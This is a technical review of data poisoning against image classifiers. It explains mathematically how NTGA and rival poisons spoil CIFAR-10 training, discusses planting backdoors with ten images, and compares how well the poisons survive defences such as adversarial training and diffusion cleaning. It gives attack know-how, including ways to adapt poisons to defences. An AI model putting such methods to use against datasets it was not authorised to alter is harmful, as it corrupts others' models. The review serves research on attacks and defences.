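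A convolutional network can detect some patterns that a linear classifier cannot, as an example with two neighbouring pixels shows. Suppose the attacker brightens both pixels in half of the cat images and darkens both in the other half. In each dog image, the attacker brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, brightening each pixel equally often. Each pixel's average change is then zero for both classes, and no weighted sum of the two changes separates cats from dogs. But the absolute value of their sum is large for every cat and zero for every dog. A convolutional network can compute this value using two small filters with ReLU, one for positive sums and one for negative.

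The working attacks all seem to use a pattern that the victim's architecture can learn easily and that survives the victim's data augmentation. Linear separability is a convenient test for one kind of easy pattern, but it is a poor guide to how strong an attack will be. Logistic regression fitted five of the poisons in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's comparison almost perfectly, but their ResNet50's accuracy on those five ranged from 30.76% to 55.32%.

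### How the kernel formula produces the pattern

Neither Yuan and Wu nor Yu and colleagues explain why an attack that perturbs each image separately should give all the images of a class something in common. A simplified calculation suggests a reason. For small $t$, the surrogate's prediction for a validation image $x_v$ is about $\eta t\sum_i k(x_v,x_i)\,y_i$. Take two classes of equal size, squared error, and the simplest possible kernel, $k(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The predictions are still close to zero, so the gradient of the validation loss with respect to training image $x_i$ is approximately

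$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx-\frac{\eta t}{d}\;y_i\sum_v y_v\,x_v.$$

The sum over $v$ is proportional to the average cat minus the average dog. It is the same for every training image, and only the label $y_i$ in front of it differs. One step of the attack therefore adds

$$p_i=-\,\epsilon\,y_i\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\bar x_{\text{cat}}-\bar x_{\text{dog}}\big).$$

Every cat receives the same pattern, which moves it towards the average dog, and every dog receives the opposite pattern, so the perturbations are perfectly separable. Real infinite-width kernels are not linear, and ten steps at a larger $t$ will make the perturbations differ from image to image, but the common part should remain when $t$ is small.

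The calculation also explains two puzzling results. The first is that NTGA drove one network's accuracy on MNIST far below chance. A pattern unrelated to the images would only leave the network without useful information at test time, but here the network learns to associate dog-like shading with cats, so it tends to get clean images wrong. The second is that GP-FNN produces poisons that work on convolutional networks, even though its kernel does not depend on the order of the pixels. An average of thousands of photographs is blurry, so the difference between two such averages consists of large smooth regions. The resulting patterns have the local similarity that Yu and colleagues found essential, and they get it from the photographs rather than from the surrogate's architecture.

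The same simple kernel shows why a faint pattern can dominate training. Let $q$ be the pattern added to cats, with $-q$ added to dogs. If $q$ is unrelated to the original images, the kernel matrix becomes

$$\hat K_{nn}\approx K_{nn}+\frac{\|q\|^2}{d}\;Y^n (Y^n)^{\!\top}.$$

The vector of labels is an eigenvector of the added matrix, with eigenvalue $n\|q\|^2/d$. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and every pixel changes by 8/255, the similarity between two images changes by only 0.001, but the eigenvalue for 4,000 images is 3.9. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, so a change that is negligible in one image can become one of the quickest ways to fit the labels when thousands of images share it.

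### Removing the pattern

If NTGA works mainly through linearly separable patterns, removing them should restore most of the lost accuracy. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, locating the separable part of the poisoned images and removing it with a linear transformation. ResNet18's test accuracy rose from 40.78% to 82.21%.

In its basic form, such a transformation is a projection. A linear classifier for ten classes uses ten directions in the space of images, one for each class's weights. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the cleaned image is

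$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

Removing at most ten of the image's 3,072 dimensions can recover about 41 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment removes the proposed cause and measures the change in the effect.

The recovery is incomplete, falling roughly ten points short of the 92% or so accuracy that ResNet18 reached with clean training in Yuan and Wu's experiments. Part of the poison may lie outside the directions that the linear classifier found, or the projection may remove useful image content along with the poison. Applying the same projection to clean images and retraining would show how much the projection itself lowers accuracy.

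### Spoiling a dataset and placing ten images

The infinite-width kernel was good enough to spoil whole datasets for architectures that it did not describe. For placing ten backdoor images, it was hardly better than choosing triggered trucks at random, even though the attacker knew the architecture. The two tasks differ in several respects, and any of them might matter:

| | NTGA | NTBA |
|---|---|---|
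| Training images the attacker controls | All of them | Ten added to about 8,000 |
| Labels | Correct | False for the added images |
| Limit on each pixel's change | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | None |
| Result the attacker wants | Any errors on clean images | One particular error, only with the trigger |
| Training time in the formula | Chosen by the attacker | Infinite |

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, stress the first difference. When an attacker perturbs the whole dataset, the victim trains only on poisoned examples. When the attacker adds examples instead, the victim minimizes its loss on the clean and poisoned data together, however many examples are added. Lu and colleagues study a case between NTGA and NTBA, in which the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy but can only add a small share of the data. They report that earlier attacks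 of this kind work best on convex models and are less adequate against deep networks. Lowering accuracy is therefore not easy in itself, but it is much easier when the network has no clean images to learn from.

Training time $t$ also matters. The two papers agree where their settings are most similar. In both, poisons designed with an infinite-width kernel at infinite $t$ did badly against residual networks. NTGA succeeded against such networks at finite $t$.

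The eigenvalues may explain these facts. A pattern shared by thousands of images has a large eigenvalue, so a network can learn it near the start of training. Differences between architectures, and between the features they will later learn, have had little effect by then, so even a crude kernel may find a pattern that many networks will learn. The block experiments are consistent with this, since the poison became damaging only when the attacker coordinated many perturbations.

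A backdoor poison needs a much more specific effect. It differs from clean trucks only in a pattern with a very small eigenvalue, which the network learns late, after its kernel has changed. The attacker then needs to know which small difference the trained network will respond to and how far the effect will spread to other triggered trucks. Both depend on the victim's learned features, which a trained kernel reflects but the infinite-width kernel does not.

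This reconciliation is an inference from separate experiments, and neither paper tests it. One difficulty is that a network's kernel changes fastest in the first few epochs, so the initial kernel may be accurate only very briefly. The poison could still work if the network has begun to use the shared pattern by then, because the features it develops next would detect the pattern better. Alternatively, NTBA's infinite-width poisons may have failed only because $t$ was infinite, and would have worked with a finite $t$.

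One experiment could decide between these accounts. An attacker would design poisons with the infinite-width kernel and with the trained network's kernel, each at several values of $t$, for two tasks: spoiling the dataset and planting a backdoor with ten images. The source images, the limit on pixel changes and the victim, Hayase and Oh's WideResNet, would stay the same throughout. If the reconciliation is right, the infinite-width kernel at small $t$ should spoil the dataset about as well as the trained kernel does, but the trained kernel should produce better backdoor images at every $t$. If the infinite-width kernel produces equally good backdoor images at some finite $t$, training time explains the earlier failure. If the trained kernel is also much better at spoiling the dataset, learned features matter for both tasks.

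## Where the poisons fail and how rival attacks compare

An owner who publishes poisoned images doesn't know which network a developer will train on them, or how. The developer may process the images first, start from weights already trained on other photographs, or train without labels. Yuan and Wu's poisons still worked when training differed from the kernel formula in several ways, including cross-entropy loss, small batches and random crops. They are much less effective against procedures meant to remove a poison.

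Later tests of the images that Yuan and Wu released show how much the results depend on the test procedure. In Yuan and Wu's own experiments, the poison from GP-CNN with $t=8$ left ResNet18 with 33.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on the released version of this poison for *APBench*, a benchmark of nine attacks and a range of defences, and got 22.76%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong, who also used released images from a convolutional surrogate, got 55.32% with a pretrained ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet18, and 83.41% with a different network and a training method designed to resist small perturbations.

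### Rival attacks

Most of the rival attacks use a finite surrogate or none at all. For error-maximizing noise, the attacker perturbs the images until a trained network gets them wrong. Error-minimizing noise works the other way round. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate and perturbing the images to lower its training loss,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{P}\ L\big(f(X^n+P;\theta),\,Y^n\big),$$

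until the images seem to have nothing left to teach. Unlike NTGA, this attack uses no validation images. Robust error-minimizing noise replaces the surrogate's ordinary training with training on perturbed images, so that the poison will survive such training in the victim. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image and needs no surrogate. Neither do the synthetic patches and autoregressive perturbations.

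The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in percent, after training on each poison. Hapuarachchi and Xiong ran the ResNet50 and VGG19 tests, and Qin and colleagues ran the ResNet18 tests. The last two columns give results for adversarial training, a defence described below.

| Attack | ResNet50, pretrained | ResNet18, standard training | VGG19, adversarial training at 4/255 | ResNet18, adversarial training at 8/255 |
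|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 55.32 | 22.76 | 83.41 | 69.70 |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21 | 15.19 | 84.91 | 76.85 |
| Error-minimizing | 30.76 | 20.78 | 72.41 | 82.51 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 52.88 | 17.47 | 51.09 | 77.46 |
| Error-maximizing | 76.56 | 6.27 | 85.11 | 79.92 |
| Synthetic patches | 47.30 | 13.06 | 85.84 | 81.38 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.21 | 14.69 | 12.20 | 14.95 |
| Autoregressive | 57.95 | 11.74 | 79.94 | 81.15 |

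Without a defence, five of the seven rival attacks did more damage than NTGA in both tests. The other two did less damage than NTGA against ResNet50 but more against ResNet18. Error-maximizing noise went from the weakest poison to the strongest, with a 70-point difference in accuracy between the tests, and autoregressive perturbations went from second weakest to second strongest.

The training procedures differ enough to explain much of this. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained ResNet50 for 30 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and no data augmentation. The network already had useful features, which such small steps may have changed little. Qin and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and used random crops and flips. They report training for 200 epochs in the main text and 50 in an appendix. The error-maximizing noise may also differ between the two tests. Qin and colleagues used a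 version that pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class, whereas Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe one that pushes it away from the right class.

NTGA's kernel surrogate also assumes that the victim starts from random weights, but a pretrained victim starts with a kernel already shaped by other photographs. No experiment has separated the effect of this mismatch from that of the small learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the 55.32% the mismatch accounts for.

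The perturbation budgets don't explain NTGA's low ranking. If NTGA changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 it is allowed, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 1.74. Qin and colleagues limited the synthetic patches to 1.30 and the autoregressive perturbations to 1.00, yet both did more damage to ResNet18 than NTGA did.

### Is the infinite surrogate the only one that transfers?

Poisons designed against one chosen network seem to transfer well to others in benchmark tests, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest that they may transfer less well and call NTGA the only prevailing clean-label, black-box generalization attack. Qin and colleagues designed error-minimizing noise against ResNet18, then trained four other architectures on the poisoned data, including DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. These four networks reached accuracies of only 13.60% to 15.62%.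 With robust error-minimizing noise, the range was 16.26% to 21.45%.

A finite network can therefore be an effective surrogate for architectures the attacker did not use. Attacks that use no surrogate are also black-box in Yuan and Wu's sense, because designing them requires no knowledge of the victim. Qin and colleagues left NTGA out of this transfer test, so the test does not directly compare it with the other attacks across the four architectures.

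Hapuarachchi and Xiong also say that NTGA beat the 2021 baselines in black-box tests but not in gray-box ones. Yuan and Wu's CIFAR-10 results contradict the gray-box claim, since NTGA did more damage than either baseline to the convolutional network whose architecture matches GP-CNN.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong also make two smaller errors about the history of these attacks, neither of which affects their measurements. They date NTGA to 2018 in their text but to 2021 in their reference list. They also describe Tsilivis and Kempe's test-time attack as the only other prevailing attack based on the NTK, which overlooks Hayase and Oh's backdoor attack.

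### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer keeps perturbing the training images to fool the current network. For a poisoned dataset, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ L\big(f(x_i+p_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the attacker's fixed perturbation, $\delta_i$ is the developer's changing one, and the radius ρ is the most that the developer may change any pixel value.

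With ρ at 4/255, half of NTGA's budget, Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, reached 83.41% accuracy when trained on NTGA's images. They give about 85% as typical for clean images, so the poison had almost no effect. Robust error-minimizing noise reduced accuracy to 51.09%, and one-pixel shortcuts reduced it to 12.20%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong group ordinary error-minimizing noise with the failures, but it still lowered accuracy by about 12 points, to 72.41%.

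Adversarial training breaks the kernel surrogate's assumption that the training images stay the same. NTGA computes one table of similarities among the poisoned images and uses it throughout training. Adversarial training changes the images at every step in response to the current weights, so the table changes too and the prediction formula no longer applies. Loo and colleagues also found, on ResNet18, that a finite network's kernel develops differently under adversarial training than under standard training. The available tests don't show which of these changes matters more.

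A linear classifier illustrates one way the defence can weaken a shared pattern. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern $q$ to cats and $-q$ to dogs, with every entry of $q$ equal to $c$ or $-c$. A classifier with weights $w$ whose signs match the pattern gains $c\|w\|_1$ in favour of the right label, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The developer's perturbation can take away $\rho\|w\|_1$, which leaves

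$$(c-\rho)\,\|w\|_1.$$

If $c$ is 8/255, half of the advantage remains when ρ is 4/255 and none remains when ρ is 8/255. The one-pixel shortcut can change its pixel by far more than either radius, so subtracting the radius hardly weakens it. This is consistent with its success in both adversarial tests.

But the calculation doesn't explain the results at 4/255. It implies that synthetic patches, which have an average strength of about 6/255, should keep some of their advantage, yet VGG19 reached 85.84% on them. A network that can learn other features may ignore a weak enough shortcut, even if the shortcut still carries some information about the label.

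NTGA looks more effective in the benchmark. At a radius of 8/255, it held ResNet18 to 69.70% accuracy, and only the one-pixel shortcut held it lower, at 14.95%. Comparing NTGA's result with ResNet18's ordinary accuracy of 94.32% would exaggerate the poison's effect, because the larger radius also makes learning from clean images harder. The same network's 82.51% on error-minimizing noise is a better baseline, and accuracy under NTGA was still about 13 points lower.

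Robust error-minimizing noise did worse here than in the VGG19 test, leaving ResNet18 at 77.46%. Qin and colleagues had designed it for an adversarial radius of 4/255, half the radius their victim used. Even an attack built to survive adversarial training may depend on guessing the victim's radius.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest using an adversarially trained surrogate in NTGA. This would be a substantial change, since NTGA doesn't train a network and its formula doesn't include perturbations that respond to the weights. An attacker could compute an empirical kernel from an adversarially trained network, as Hayase and Oh did with an ordinary one. That kernel would reflect the more robust features, but the formula would still treat the training images as fixed.

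### Grayscale, compression and cleaning

A developer can also process the images before training. These are the accuracies of ResNet18 in the benchmark, in percent:

| Procedure | On NTGA's images | Range over the other eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.76 | 6.27–70.38 |
| CutMix (mixing patches from different images) | 12.91 | 12.60–67.12 |
| Two bits per colour value | 59.32 | 36.14–74.82 |
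| Grayscale | 70.41 | 11.01–92.27 |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | 68.72 | 78.48–85.44 |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 86.22 | 66.16–88.60 |
| Training on the worst of five augmented copies | 86.78 | 77.99–93.61 |

Ordinary augmentation doesn't help against NTGA, and accuracy even fell with CutMix, but converting the images to greyscale tripled accuracy. Greyscale conversion takes a weighted average of red, green and blue, usually with weights of about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. If the poison adds 8 steps to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green, the grey value changes by only about 1.4 steps. A poison that changes all three colours equally changes the grey value by the same amount.

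The recovery is incomplete, and the loss of colour can't explain all of the gap between 70.41% and normal accuracy, because the same network reached 92.27% on grayscale images with robust error-minimizing noise. NTGA resisted JPEG compression better than the other eight poisons. Smoothness may help, since JPEG discards fine detail first and a small $t$ makes NTGA's perturbations look smooth. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the network reached 80.14% after compression on the synthetic patches, which are also smooth.

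NTGA computes its kernel for the images $X^n+P$, assuming that the developer trains on them unchanged. If the developer first applies a transformation $h$, the network trains on $h(X^n+P)$ instead. An attacker who expects grayscale conversion could include it in the kernel by replacing each similarity $k(x,x')$ with $k(h(x),h(x'))$. Grayscale conversion is linear, so the attacker could still differentiate the formula. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so the attacker would need a smooth approximation of it. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that Liu and colleagues adapted error-minimizing noise and synthetic patches to such defences, but not NTGA.

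The benchmark also includes Gaussian blur, and training on NTGA's images after blurring gave only 19.95% accuracy. This result is weak evidence about blurring as a defence, because the filter leaves the images essentially unchanged. It covers three by three pixels, but its standard deviation is only 0.1 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have almost no weight.

Diffusion-based cleaning recovers more accuracy. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. In a defence called AVATAR, the developer adds noise to each poisoned image to obscure the faint perturbation. The model then removes the noise, producing a natural-looking image that may not contain the perturbation. Qin and colleagues started removing noise from step 60 of 1,000 to preserve most of the original picture, and a ResNet18 trained on the cleaned NTGA images reached 86.22%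 accuracy.

This again changes the training images rather than the network, so the poison could fail even if the kernel were accurate. The defence requires a diffusion model trained on suitable images, which a developer might not have if the owner controls most of the available pictures of a subject. The last procedure in the table needs no diffusion model. For each image, the developer makes five strongly altered copies and trains on the one with the highest loss. This recovered slightly more accuracy than diffusion, but it also changes the training images according to the network's current weights, as adversarial training does.

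### Training without labels

Contrastive learning removes a more basic part of NTGA's surrogate, the use of labels to train the network. SimCLR, a common method of this kind, makes two randomly altered versions of each photograph and trains a network to give them similar features, while giving different photographs different features. The developer uses labels only afterwards, to train a simple classifier on these features.

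The kernel formula contains the labels $Y^n$ and describes a network that minimizes its error on them. SimCLR minimizes a different loss without labels, so the formula doesn't describe its training even for an infinitely wide network. In supervised training, a pattern shared by all cat pictures gives the network a quick way to predict "cat", but SimCLR trains the network to tell cat pictures apart, which a shared pattern doesn't help with. The pattern could still affect the final classifier if the features preserve it.

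Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) for the finding that NTGA is ineffective against SimCLR, but give no accuracy figure. Poisons designed for contrastive learning can harm it. In the benchmark, one of them left ResNet18 with 47.25% accuracy after SimCLR training and 53.78% after training with MoCo-v2, a similar method.

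Conversely, poisons designed for contrastive learning can fail against supervised learning. Qin and colleagues describe the same attack as effective only when the victim trains without labels. Another attack adds linearly separable patterns to harm both kinds of training, but it left SimCLR at 57.10%, about ten points higher. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore treats transfer between learning methods as a separate problem. Averaging over infinitely many initial weights does not solve it, because every network in that average learns from labels.

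### The cost of making a poison

NTGA takes five hours on CIFAR-10, compared with days for DeepConfuse and half an hour for error-maximizing noise. Yu and colleagues' synthetic attack takes under three seconds, which makes it several thousand times faster than NTGA, although they describe it in their conclusion as an order of magnitude faster than existing attacks.

*Efficient Availability Attacks* argues that speed matters more for an owner who keeps publishing new images, because a small share of clean data can spoil the protection. With the paper's strengthened version of error-minimizing noise, accuracy after supervised training was 75.6% when 95% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, 82.2% at 90% and 87.6% at 80%. With SimCLR, it was 69.7%, 74.5% and 79.7%. These figures don't include NTGA, but Yuan and Wu found that NTGA also weakened when some images were left clean. An owner therefore has to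 poison new images before a developer can collect them.

An owner who adds images to a published dataset can poison them simply with the synthetic attack, by adding the pattern for each image's class. Small additions are a problem for NTGA, because poisons designed for one image at a time did almost no damage in Yuan and Wu's experiments. The owner could compute the new perturbations together with the published ones, keeping the published images fixed, but Yuan and Wu did not test this.

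### Differentiating through real training

An attacker can use an actual training run instead of the kernel formula, as *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* does. Its metagradient attack lowered accuracy by 14 points with only 2.5% of the training images poisoned, while the attacks above need to poison nearly all of them. But it also had more freedom than NTGA, because it could set pixels to any valid value and change the labels.

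Back-gradient optimization saves memory by running the updates in reverse. The metagradient method instead fixes all the randomness in training, so that it can replay any part of the run exactly. It works as follows:

1. Divide the run into $k$ segments and save the state at the start of each.
2. Take the last segment, replay it from its saved state, and divide it into $k$ shorter segments in the same way.
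3. Continue until a segment is short enough to hold all its states in memory, and differentiate back through it.
4. Discard those states and move to the segment before it.

For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k\log_kT$ states and running training $1+\log_kT$ times. With 4,096 steps and $k=16$, that means storing about 48 states instead of 4,096 and running training four times. Each gradient still requires a lot of computation, since differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as much as the step's ordinary backward pass. The attacker then changes the poison and repeats the process.

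An exact gradient isn't enough if it changes abruptly when the poison changes slightly. For ordinary training, the researchers often got infinite or unhelpful gradients. They tested different designs of a nine-layer residual network by measuring whether the effect of a small change to 1,000 training images kept its sign when they made the change larger. Wider layers helped, as did placing batch normalization before the nonlinearity and scaling down the network's final output. Smoother designs were also much easier to attack.

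This is partial evidence, from finite networks in real training, for Yuan and Wu's view that width makes the attacker's problem smoother. It doesn't show that the resulting poisons transfer better. Smoothness also may not require a fixed kernel, because scaling the output down made the problem smoother even though, by Chizat and colleagues' analysis, it should make training less lazy.

The poison kept working when the researchers trained new networks from fresh random weights on reshuffled data. It was also about 70% as effective on a victim with a standard design as on one that shared the surrogate's design. The surrogate differed from the standard design by using average pooling, placing batch normalization elsewhere and scaling the output down by a factor of ten. This is a useful test of transfer, but the two designs are similar. The main experiments include no victim from a different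 family, such as DenseNet, and none trained adversarially or without labels.

Metagradients remove the need for a kernel, but an attacker facing an unknown victim still has to choose a surrogate, which is now a complete training procedure instead of a formula. This could help because the attacker can include pooling, augmentation or a pretrained start, all of which NTGA's surrogates leave out, but it also adds choices that the attacker could get wrong.

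A fair comparison would run NTGA and the metagradient attack on the same task and train several unrelated architectures on each poisoned dataset. Both attacks would control the whole dataset, keep the correct labels and change each pixel by at most 8/255. A second test would let NTGA alter only 2.5% of the images, with the same freedom over pixels and labels as the metagradient attack. If NTGA's poison failed in this second test while the metagradient poison transferred, the metagradient attack's advantage would have to come from modelling real training more closely.
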